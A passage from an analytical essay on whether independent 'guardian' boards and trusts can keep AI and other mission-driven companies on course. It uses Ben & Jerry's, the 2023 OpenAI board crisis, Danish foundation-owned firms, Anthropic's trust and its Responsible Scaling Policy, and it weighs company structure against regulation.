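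The directors did gain some concessions by suing Unilever. Under the settlement, as later amended, Unilever promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. It also agreed to pay $5 million in total to humanitarian and human rights groups, subject to its consent, but the two sides then fought over which groups should get the money. Fried and Reiter treat these concessions as funds the directors extracted for favored recipients. A director whose main concern was the Palestinians' welfare might have considered them a partial success.

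The guardians eventually lost their seats as well. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and the new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service. This made chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

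The case shows that guardians with some power can do more damage than guardians with more or less. The directors could refuse to renew a license, but they could not stop Unilever from giving the licensee the business. If they had been able to block that transfer, as they claimed they were entitled to, Unilever would still have suffered the backlash, but the directors might have got what they wanted. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

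They also argue that the decision fell outside the directors' mandate. The company's listed priorities covered issues such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk, and its charter called the mission "nonpartisan". If they are right, the arrangement was partly at fault, because it let guardians announce a policy before anyone had settled whether they had the authority to make it.

### Five days at OpenAI

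OpenAI's guardians had much more power. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit parent fully controlled the for-profit company and apparently were obliged only to serve the mission. Four of the six voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, who resigned in protest.

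On November 17, the four directors told Altman he was dismissed and announced it immediately afterwards. They gave only a few minutes' notice to Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Investors campaigned for Altman's return, and Microsoft announced that he, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. On November 20, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned.

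Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company collapse. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The reply makes sense if the mission is to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure employees.

On November 22 the board agreed to reinstate Altman. All the directors except D'Angelo gave up their seats, and Microsoft gained the right to appoint a board observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati later left and started competing AI companies.

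Fried and Reiter also consider the OpenAI case double trouble, but the evidence of harm to investors and to the mission is weaker here. The directors put investors at risk of losing everything, but the investors kept their stakes, and within three months OpenAI had arranged a share sale that valued it at nearly three times what it was worth the year before. On the mission, Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, because the most safety-minded researchers reportedly left along with most of the guardians.

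Some later testimony supports this view. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described how OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024. But she had seen the company shift toward commercial products during her years there, so it might have disbanded the teams anyway. The guardians' mission also covered humanity as a whole, so if research at Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, makes AI safer, his departure may have served the mission even if it left OpenAI worse off.

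### Rash guardians or defeated ones

Fried and Reiter read the episode as a reckless gamble with a valuable company by people who had little of their own at stake. *Amoral Drift* supports a different reading, in which the guardians did their job and superstakeholders defeated them. Both readings explain why Altman returned, but they suggest opposite reforms. The company should restrain the guardians' successors if the guardians were rash, but if they were doing their job, it should strengthen the guardians or depend less on its staff and its cloud supplier.

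Several facts would help to separate the two readings.

| What an observer would want to know | Answer that suggests rashness | Answer that suggests defeat |
|---|---|---|
| How did the directors reach their decision? | Quickly, on thin evidence | Slowly, on evidence from several people |
| Had they prepared for the reaction? | They had no plan for staff or Microsoft | They had a sound plan, but their opponents had more leverage |
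| Why did employees threaten to leave? | The directors would not explain themselves | They feared for their shares and had another job waiting |
| Would a well-explained dismissal have lasted? | Probably | Probably not |

Much of the new evidence comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims, but by then most of the main figures had testified under oath.

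Their testimony makes it hard to argue that the directors decided in haste. Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document on what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Murati, who was not on the board, similarly complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

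Altman disputed this, saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The directors' worry was still reasonable. McCauley testified that they doubted whether they could trust what he told them, and guardians who cannot trust the chief executive's reports can hardly judge whether a product is safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed disputed facts from Musk's lawyers, so it concerns a board's duty and does not establish what Altman did.

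The directors look much worse on preparation. Sutskever said he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and at first had not known about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not known of the dismissal beforehand and could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella was hardly neutral, since he wanted to protect Microsoft's investment, but Sutskever's account also suggests that the directors had not planned for the days after the vote. Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. They may have thought this would best protect the mission, but it was unlikely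 to reassure employees who had just lost their chief executive.

The testimony about the staff supports both readings. McCauley said the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". If so, employees heard the dismissed executives' version, and the board gave them little reason to doubt it. A better explanation might have kept some of them on the directors' side. But by November 18, just one day after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, California Insider reported. Nadella said he wanted to keep recruiters from hiring them away. His offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could carry it out without risking unemployment.

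Nobody knows how many of the 700 signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many because of their shares, and how many because they had heard no good reason for his dismissal. Murati signed even though she had her own complaints about him.

Sutskever's change of mind is the best evidence of how the threat worked. He testified that he reversed course because he felt the company "would be destroyed" otherwise, CTech reported. In this he resembles Weiss's sincere guardian, who gives way because she values what the company can do. But Sutskever was also a superstakeholder, with a stake worth about $7 billion by the time he testified. Although its value in 2023 is unclear, he had more to lose than a guardian without shares.

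The testimony suggests that the directors thought carefully about whether to dismiss Altman but were careless in how they did it, and that their opponents might have beaten even a better-prepared board. The two readings can therefore both be partly right. Suppose the dismissal had a 10% chance of lasting as the directors handled it, and would have had a 40% chance with proper preparation. Their carelessness would then have reduced the chance of success by 30 percentage points, but even a careful board would probably have lost.

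Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, since such directors would have had good reason to call Microsoft first. But the same directors might have decided not to fight over the honesty of a chief executive who was making money for investors.

### How much two failures prove

Guardians failed at two of the three companies, but three cases are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. If every such company had the same independent chance of failure, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 9% to 99%.

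The estimated risk of a crisis also depends on whether one counts companies or years. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before their public crisis. OpenAI's lasted about four and a half years before theirs and have gone another three without a second. Anthropic's trust has existed for about three and a half years. That makes two crises in 32 years, or one every 16. At that rate, a company would have about a 28% chance of a crisis within five years and a 72% chance within twenty. These figures are very rough, but they show that two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's can be consistent with a serious long-run risk. They also suggest that investors who plan to sell within a few years have less to fear than two failures in three companies would imply.

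The sample may be biased too. Fried and Reiter believe they have examined every company of this kind, but Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are well known partly because their disputes were public. A private company whose guardians quietly did a good job would attract few reporters. If there were eight such companies, the failure rate would fall from two in three to two in eleven.

The choice of which companies to include is also open to hindsight bias. Fried and Reiter leave out Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey because the missions of the bodies that control them fit investors' interests. The distinction is sensible, but someone who read Ben & Jerry's list of social priorities in 2010 might have put the company in the same group. Its mission looks sharply opposed to investors' interests mainly because of what the directors did in 2021.

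Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, but they do not say which dispute it was or who engaged him. Most of their account of Ben & Jerry's rests on contracts, court filings and news reports that others can check, although many of the filings are Unilever's. Their views on the directors' motives deserve more caution. For example, they suggest that the directors would not have wanted to keep the brand in Israel even if they could have withdrawn from only the territories. They concede that people's motives are often hidden, and that OpenAI's directors may simply have disliked Altman.

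### Whether it could happen again

Despite the phrase "double trouble," Fried and Reiter claim only that fully insulated guardians are risky, and they accept that such an arrangement could work indefinitely. They do not know whether OpenAI's guardians leave the public better off, or why Anthropic has avoided a crisis. The reason may be the kill switch, the trustees' narrower powers, the people involved or the company's youth. Their firmest prediction is that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians.

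They do not expect OpenAI's guardians to attempt anything similar soon, even though the 2025 restructuring left them with much the same power. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because others expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Competitors have caught up, so slowing OpenAI down would now do less for the public. The directors have also seen that employees can take a blocked project elsewhere.

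Fried and Reiter expect the danger to grow over time, as new people take over and circumstances change. Nobody who set up the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 would have imagined that it would fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. For now, though, the failure of 2023 may have made OpenAI's guardians more timid. A director with serious doubts about the chief executive knows what happened to the last directors who acted on theirs, so the earlier board's overreach may have made drift more likely under its successor.

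## The view that a well-designed structure can hold

The people who design purpose-driven companies accept that guardians may give in to financial pressure or act rashly, but they think good rules can make each less likely. Their argument starts with charities and day care centers, because giving up profit is an old way to make a promise believable.

### Why giving up profit can make a promise credible

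The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits tend to arise where buyers cannot easily check what they are getting. Parents, for example, cannot watch a day care center after they drop off a child, so they cannot easily tell whether it has as many carers as it promised. The people who control a nonprofit can draw a salary but cannot take its surplus, so they gain less than an ordinary owner would by charging for five carers and employing three. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, call the nonprofit form "a crude form of consumer protection".

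The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a model in 2001. An owner promises a certain quality that buyers cannot check before they pay. Cutting quality saves her money but costs her something in conscience and reputation. She makes the cut if

share of the saving she can enjoy × saving > cost to her.

Suppose cutting quality saves 10 but means a loss of 6 for whoever runs the organization. An ordinary owner keeps the whole saving, so she comes out 4 ahead and makes the cut. The head of a nonprofit cannot pay herself the money, but she can spend it on a nicer office or an easier schedule. If these are worth half as much to her as cash, she would gain 5 and lose 6, so she leaves quality alone even if she is no more honest than the ordinary owner.

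Even a selfish founder has a reason to give up profit, because buyers can see whether they are dealing with a nonprofit or an ordinary owner. Suppose good child care costs $60 a day per child and poor care costs $50. Parents would pay $100 for good care but only $70 for poor care. They expect an ordinary owner to cut corners, so they pay her $70. She spends $50 and loses the equivalent of $6 to guilt and a damaged reputation, which leaves her with $14. Parents trust the nonprofit, so they pay it $100. Its head spends $60 and enjoys half of the remaining $40, or $20. But if parents would pay $85 for poor care, the ordinary owner would end up with $29, and a selfish founder would choose profit.

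An AI company fits this model only in part. A bank that uses AI to check loan applications may pay more to a supplier it trusts. But most of the people an AI-designed pathogen could kill are not customers, so they don't pay extra for caution. The founder of an AI company therefore earns less by restricting herself than the founder of a good day care center does, and she has to want the restrictions partly for their own sake.

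The size of the temptation also matters. If the cut saves 14 instead of 10, the nonprofit's head gains 7 and makes the cut. A launch can be worth billions to an AI company, so halving the gain would hardly help. A guardian who owns no shares gains nothing from the launch however much it earns, which is a good reason to keep guardians' stakes at zero. But she can only stop what she hears about, and the engineers and managers below her may own many shares.

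Weak incentives can also lead to waste. Suppose switching to a cheaper supplier would save 10 without affecting quality, but would take effort that the person in charge values at 6. An ordinary owner, who keeps the savings, makes the switch, but the head of a nonprofit does not. Hansmann's theory therefore predicts that nonprofits will be both more trustworthy and more wasteful than ordinary firms.

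A fixed salary may suit guardians better than the pay for results that critics say companies cannot offer them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whose work Hansmann and Thomsen discuss, showed that a fixed salary can be best when only part of a job is measurable, because a bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest. An AI company can measure revenue much more easily than disasters avoided, so a bonus would probably make its guardians worse at their job. But a fixed salary works only if they already want to do the job well.

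### What happened at companies that foundations own

Denmark is the best place to check whether weak incentives lead to waste. Foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, according to Hansmann and Thomsen, who call them industrial foundations. The controlling stake usually came from a founder who irrevocably gave up his shares late in life. Foundation directors typically choose their own successors, and no shareholder can remove them. They earn a fixed fee that averages a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies get. Their average age is 64, so few can be hoping the post will lead to a better one.

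People with so little to gain or lose might run their companies badly. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms were far larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the researchers adjusted for size and also compared them separately with large firms and with family firms.

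| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms | After adjusting for other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that closed or merged | 1.5% | 2.8% | Still lower, but not clearly lower than at family firms |
| Share of assets that owners' capital paid for | 52% | 42% | Still higher in every comparison |
| Average number of top managers leaving | 0.13 | 0.07 | Lower, because foundation-owned firms have more managers to lose |
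| Score for long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | Still higher in every comparison |

The difference in borrowing is the most convincing. Foundation-owned firms financed 48% of their assets with debt and other liabilities, compared with 58% at other firms, which helps them get through a bad year. The lower rate of closures is weaker evidence than it seems, because closures include mergers, and a foundation that refuses to sell its company rules some of those out. However, separate estimates of how long firms survive favored foundation ownership in every comparison, including the one with family firms. The advantage in long-term behavior is statistically clear but small.

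Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped to fund some of this research. A *Corrigendum* by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added the missing acknowledgment. The figures come largely from official registers and company accounts, so this funding doesn't justify dismissing them, but a replication by researchers with other funding would be useful.

Hansmann and Thomsen summarize earlier studies that found foundation-owned firms earned about as much on their owners' capital as other Danish companies, with steadier earnings. They give three reasons for caution. Foreign buyers often take over highly profitable Danish companies that have no foundation to refuse the offer, which removes those companies from the comparison. Foundations may also earn a high average return because they have money for only their best projects. Finally, the smaller foundation-owned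 firms did worse than other companies, while the larger ones did better.

Founders also tend to create foundations for companies that are already successful. But half of the foundations in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample of 110 firms had been in control for more than fifty years, and an early advantage seems unlikely to last that long under bad owners. The studies suggest that a board nobody can remove need not ruin a company, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. They do not show that foundations make companies more profitable.

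Danish banks are the exception. After a 1988 law, 17 savings associations became companies controlled by foundations, and only six survived to 2009. Some of the others may have merged, but several banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and observers partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. These directors also held no shares, so giving guardians no financial stake does not make a company cautious if nobody monitors its managers.

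Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors of an industrial foundation come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and take pride in looking after what he built. The banks had no admired founder, since the state had created their foundations. This is a conjecture, but even if it is right, the benefit may not carry over to AI companies, whose founders are alive and in charge. A Danish director who is loyal to a dead founder follows a charter that the founder can no longer change, while a trustee may find it hard to tell a living founder that he is wrong.

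### Keeping guardians at a distance from managers

Some foundations supervise their companies better than others. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Hansmann and Thomsen, offers one explanation: managerial distance, or how far a foundation's board stays from the daily running of the company. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and declare which one they are acting for. At the other, the foundation has its own directors, staff and offices. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance makes the foundation's directors "virtual owners", who see the company roughly as outside owners would.

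Hansmann and Thomsen tested a similar idea on the 110 Danish firms by giving each foundation a score from 0 to 5. A foundation got one point each for sharing no more than two directors with its company, having a separate address, owning more than one company, having a general charitable purpose, and having outside investors who held some of the company's shares. Companies whose foundations scored higher earned more on their assets. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distant directors may be harder for managers to win over, or may identify more strongly with the role the founder gave them, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

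The study measured success by profit, so it does not show that distance helps guardians protect a mission. Some of the features it scores also draw attention to profit. The score gives a point for a charitable purpose because directors with money to give away have a reason to want the company to earn more. Listed shares give directors a daily outside assessment of the company's finances, but no market prices its safety. The advantage of distance most likely to carry over to AI is that managers find it harder to win over people they do not work alongside.

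By this measure, Anthropic's trust looks better designed than OpenAI's foundation. Fried and Reiter found that none of the directors Anthropic's trustees had appointed was a trustee, whereas all but one of the foundation's directors were due to sit on OpenAI's company board. But they suggest that company directors who do not serve on the foundation might feel less attached to its mission. Distance from the managers may help a guardian judge them fairly, but with every extra layer between the guardian and a decision, the mission is more likely to be neglected.

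### Hershey and Novo Nordisk as precedents

A charitable trust that supports a school for needy children controls Hershey. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling stake so that the school would depend less on one company. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might harm the local community, and he won a temporary court order against it. The trustees soon abandoned the plan, and the price fell to $65.

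In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff took these price movements as evidence that the trust's control was costing shareholders money. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one incident at one company, and that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry's average over the four years around it. Both can be right, because a company can do well under a trust and still be worth more to a bidder. Bidders usually pay extra for control, so the jump in price does not show that the trustees had run Hershey badly.

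The episode also weakens the case for relying on guardians. The trust still controls Hershey because an elected official stopped the trustees from selling. The trustees were probably not betraying their mission, since the school might have been safer with more varied investments. The official was defending the town, which was not the trust's main beneficiary. Someone who looked only at how long the trust had kept control would wrongly conclude that the trustees had resisted a sale.

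Fried and Reiter do not think either Hershey or Novo Nordisk should reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep funding the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. One is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, which Fried and Reiter think it can do simply by keeping control. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which require money from the company. Fried and Reiter add that the same reasoning may apply to most, if not all, foundation-owned companies in Denmark.

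*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, draws a similar distinction between nonprofits that own a business to fund good causes and those that control one to change how it behaves. It puts Novo Nordisk in the first group and OpenAI, before its 2025 restructuring, in the second. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, are more hopeful about these companies as a whole and argue that a shared purpose can partly substitute for shareholder control. Eldar and Ørberg respond that companies such as Novo Nordisk maximize their cash flows much as their competitors do.

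The objection removes most of this evidence's value for AI. A foundation whose mission needs profit seldom has to choose between the two, so its record reveals little about what guardians would do if a safer product earned $3 billion less. The Danish studies did not count such choices or measure harm to the public. Outsiders also may not benefit when the owners' claim on profit weakens. Draheim and Franke (2017) found in *Foundation owned firms* that German foundation-owned firms used more labor than matched firms, so the people closest to the company may benefit first.

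Danish foundations still offer some evidence for this view. They can and generally do refuse to sell their companies, even though buyers often pay a premium, so they give up money for a purpose. If a company is worth $10 billion on the market and a bidder offers $12.5 billion, a foundation that owns 60% gives up $1.5 billion by saying no. These refusals show that people who own no shares themselves can turn down a great deal of money for decades. But refusing to sell is an easy kind of sacrifice because managers and workers often want the company to stay independent too, whereas a guardian at an AI company who delays a launch may have to disappoint the whole staff.

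Companies controlled by Danish foundations also borrow little and fund much of their growth from past profits. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that outside capital may be expensive for such a company once its own money runs out. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have needed tens of billions of dollars in outside capital, and each round of fundraising gives investors a chance to ask for changes. Eldar and Ørberg would therefore make independence from investors the main safeguard for companies that control a business in order to change its behavior, ahead of independence from founders or donors.

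The relevance of the Danish record also depends on how often safety and profit conflict. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that the two go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads commercially. If the founders are right, Anthropic resembles Novo Nordisk more than Fried and Reiter allow, and its trustees will seldom be needed because they will seldom face a hard choice between safety and profit. The trust matters most in cases where the founders are wrong and the two conflict, and the Danish evidence is weakest on those cases.

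OpenAI may be moving closer to the Danish model for another reason. Eldar and Ørberg note that, besides removing the profit cap, its restructuring gave its nonprofit a 26% stake and shifted the nonprofit toward funding causes such as health. They see this as a shift toward owning a business for income. If that shift continues, Danish foundations will become a better guide to OpenAI's behavior, because its guardians will have a stronger reason to want profit.

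### The conditions supporters set

The broadest case for these structures comes from advocates of steward-ownership, in which the people who hold the votes cannot sell the company or keep its profits. At Bosch, for example, Fried and Reiter report that a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares without control, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. The people who control the company do not receive its profits, most of which go to the charity. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* presents foundation ownership as a model of business that puts resilience, long-term value and trust first. The Danish figures on debt and survival support the claim about resilience, but they provide much less evidence of wider benefits to society.

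The useful part of this argument for AI companies is a list of conditions that make failure less likely. Supporters describe these conditions differently, and most of the conditions reduce one danger but add another.

| Condition | Failure it helps to prevent | Danger that remains or grows |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians have no financial stake | Capture, and the drift that follows it | They may be careless with other people's money |
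| Their power grows in stages | Overreach by untested guardians | The company may set its habits before they can object |
| They can get information | Misfire, and drift that nobody notices | They may come to rely on the managers who supply it |
| Their mandate is narrow | Overreach | A misfire, if the mandate leaves out a new danger |
| Succession is reliable | Capture and slow drift | Guardians may choose people who think as they do |
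| Investors cannot easily change the rules | Removal of the structure | Bad guardians are harder to replace |

TIME reported that Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they meet the first condition. A guardian can still care about profit for other reasons. Fried and Reiter point out that the directors of OpenAI's foundation can direct its share of the company's gains to causes they favor. A director who wants to cure a disease may be reluctant to block a launch that would pay for the research, though she gets none of the money herself.

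Morley and colleagues say Anthropic regards its trust as a "modest experiment", which helps to explain why it gave the trustees power in stages. At first they could elect only one of five directors, which limited the damage untested trustees could do. They would gain the right to elect a majority later, as time passed or the company raised money. The designers also made the stockholder majority required for the kill switch increase over time, because experience with the trust would accumulate and the need for commitment would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

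The first of those reasons depends on having time to gain experience. According to Fried and Reiter, the trustees were to gain the right to elect a majority in May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By May 2024 Anthropic had already passed its fundraising milestones, and TIME expected the right to take effect that November. That would have shortened the trial period from 47 months after the trust's creation to about 17. Making power depend on experience alone would avoid this, but a fast-growing company might then release several generations of powerful models before its trustees could do much about them.

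Access to information is the condition that companies can most easily satisfy on paper. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also give them advance notice of certain major decisions. Fried and Reiter put the notice for some major transactions at five days, which is enough time to object but hardly enough for a part-time trustee to commission an independent technical review.

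A right to ask questions helps trustees only if they know what to ask. A trustee who has not heard that managers cut testing from twelve weeks to six will not ask why. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that many company directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. This could be an internal audit team or an ethics board that can commission outside tests and hear from whistleblowers. Overseers also need access before the company decides. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without using its existing channel to consult them.

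The case for a narrow mandate rests partly on Ben & Jerry's, where the directors arguably exceeded theirs. The charter of the Danish Hempel Foundation shows one way to write such a mandate. The foundation must first secure its companies' future on a sound business basis, and only then may it support charities. A director who has to choose between a new factory and a larger donation therefore knows that the factory comes first. Anthropic's trustees have no such ranking. Their purpose combines profit, the public mission and the interests of people the company affects, and Fried and Reiter note that the trustees may weigh these as they like.

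Anthropic's trustees have narrow powers. They act mainly by choosing directors, so they could not announce a boycott or cancel a product themselves. This makes sudden overreach less likely without requiring anyone to foresee which dangers will matter in ten years. But it does not settle what the trustees should aim for, and trustees who always put profit first would not obviously be breaking their rules. A company that wanted more protection against drift could rank safety above profit for a defined set of decisions, such as whether to release models that can help design weapons, and balance a broader set of goals in other decisions.

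Whether the structure outlasts its designers depends on how trustees are replaced. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues say the one-year terms ensure that trustees often reassess one another. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped paying attention, but equally one who keeps raising objections. The trust has room for five trustees but had three in January 2026, so losing one could change the balance of opinion considerably.

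The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. An outside body has its own reputation to protect and is harder for a chief executive to influence than a few trustees choosing a new colleague. AI has no obvious equivalent, because many of the universities and institutes with the right expertise also take money from AI companies. Several bodies that each appointed one trustee would be harder to capture than one body that appointed them all, though the trustees they chose might not agree on what the mission required.

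None of these conditions prevents irrelevance, since even guardians with perfect information and no interest in money can restrain only their own company.

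## The view that company structure cannot replace regulation

A guardian who blocks a dangerous release changes what one company sells, but the public's safety also depends on what other companies sell. A company's structure can therefore work as its designers hoped and still do little to protect the public. Fried and Reiter come close to this view, although they write mainly about the risk to investors. They expect "unguarded" companies to quickly pursue any profitable opportunity that a "guarded" one gives up for its mission. Guardians at one or two companies would then do society little good, and they tell regulators not to count on most of the industry appointing guardians voluntarily.

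### How rivals undo a company's restraint

A short formula expresses the argument:

harm avoided = harm forgone × (1 − displacement)

Harm forgone is the expected harm from the company's own release. Suppose a company declines to release a model that carries 10 units of expected harm, and rivals' models cause 80% of that harm anyway. The company gives up all of its profit on the model and avoids 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 units of harm, a fifth of the harm forgone.

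Displacement can exceed 100%. If 80% of the users go to rivals whose weaker safeguards let each user do one and a half times as much harm, the result is 12 units of harm, compared with 10 if the careful company had gone ahead.

The formula fits some dangers better than others. A criminal who cannot get one company's model will look for another, so displacement may be high. But when a company stops training, its rivals do not take over the risk of an accident during that training. Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance this year of losing control of a system, with disastrous results for everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 9.75%, and it falls to 5% if one pauses. With ten such developers, one company's pause reduces the chance only from about 40% to 37%. The pause removes that company's whole contribution to the danger in both cases, but with ten developers most of the danger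 remains.

### What a lead or a delay can achieve

A company that is ahead of its rivals can sometimes prevent harm by delaying a release. Suppose a new model helps criminals break into software and does 1 unit of harm a month until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. If defenders need ten months with the model to fix them, an immediate release would cause 10 units of harm. The company could instead let defenders use the model before releasing it generally.

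| Length of delay | When a rival releases an equal model | Do defenders get early access? | Harm the delay would avoid without rivals | Harm it avoids in fact | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | After 4 months | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 8 months | After 4 months | Yes | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 months | After 12 months | Yes | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 8 months | After 4 months | No | 0 | 0 | Nothing to undo |

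Further delay achieves nothing once a rival has released an equally capable model. It also achieves nothing if nobody uses the time, because the same ten months of harm start later. A guardian who secures a delay therefore needs to ask what defenders will do with the time.

Leads in AI seem to be short. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best paid ones by about four months on average. It adds that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. Rivals may take longer than this average to match a particular dangerous ability, but a company can usually expect its restraint to delay the spread of that ability by months rather than years.

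### Why Strine wants rules for every company

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks people are too easily persuaded that a new technology needs a new kind of trust in its makers. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) points to tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, which companies sold at a profit while other people suffered the damage. Shareholders often took their profits and never fully compensated society. He compares such markets to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive.

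His main remedy is to make companies that use AI strictly liable, at least at first, for the harm it does to others, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A company could not excuse itself by saying it did not understand how its system worked. Later, the law might allow a defense for companies with reliable evidence that their systems were safe.

In the earlier example, a two-month delay costs $500 million in sales but prevents $2 billion of expected harm. If the developer were liable for all of that harm, the delay would leave its shareholders $1.5 billion better off, so they would want it even without a guardian. They would break even if victims recovered 25% of their losses. Rivals would face similar liability, so they would also have less reason to do what the company declined to do.

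Liability works least well for the largest disasters. A company worth $1.75 trillion cannot pay for a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Strine would also hold the company's owners liable, up to individual investors if necessary, but their money is limited too. The law therefore has to block the release of AI systems that pose such risks. Strine would require companies to show from experience that their AI is safer and more reliable than human decisions alone. A bank could do this for a system that screens loans, but a company cannot gather this evidence for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

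Companies can also avoid national rules by moving abroad. Strine observes that dangerous AI is dangerous everywhere, no matter which company releases it or where that company is legally based. He therefore wants the European Union, the United States and other wealthy countries to cooperate, and he worries that tax havens will attract AI companies by offering to shield them from liability.

He also worries that companies will use their money to weaken the rules. He would require American companies to get approval from a supermajority of stockholders for any political spending plan, and bar them from giving to partisan committees. This matters particularly for purpose-driven companies, because a guardian who can do little about rivals' products may still be able to stop her own company from lobbying against a law that would bind them all.

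Strine's case for outside rules is stronger than his case that they are likely to be adopted. He saw common ground between the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic has used the displacement argument to explain why it weakened a promise. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment.

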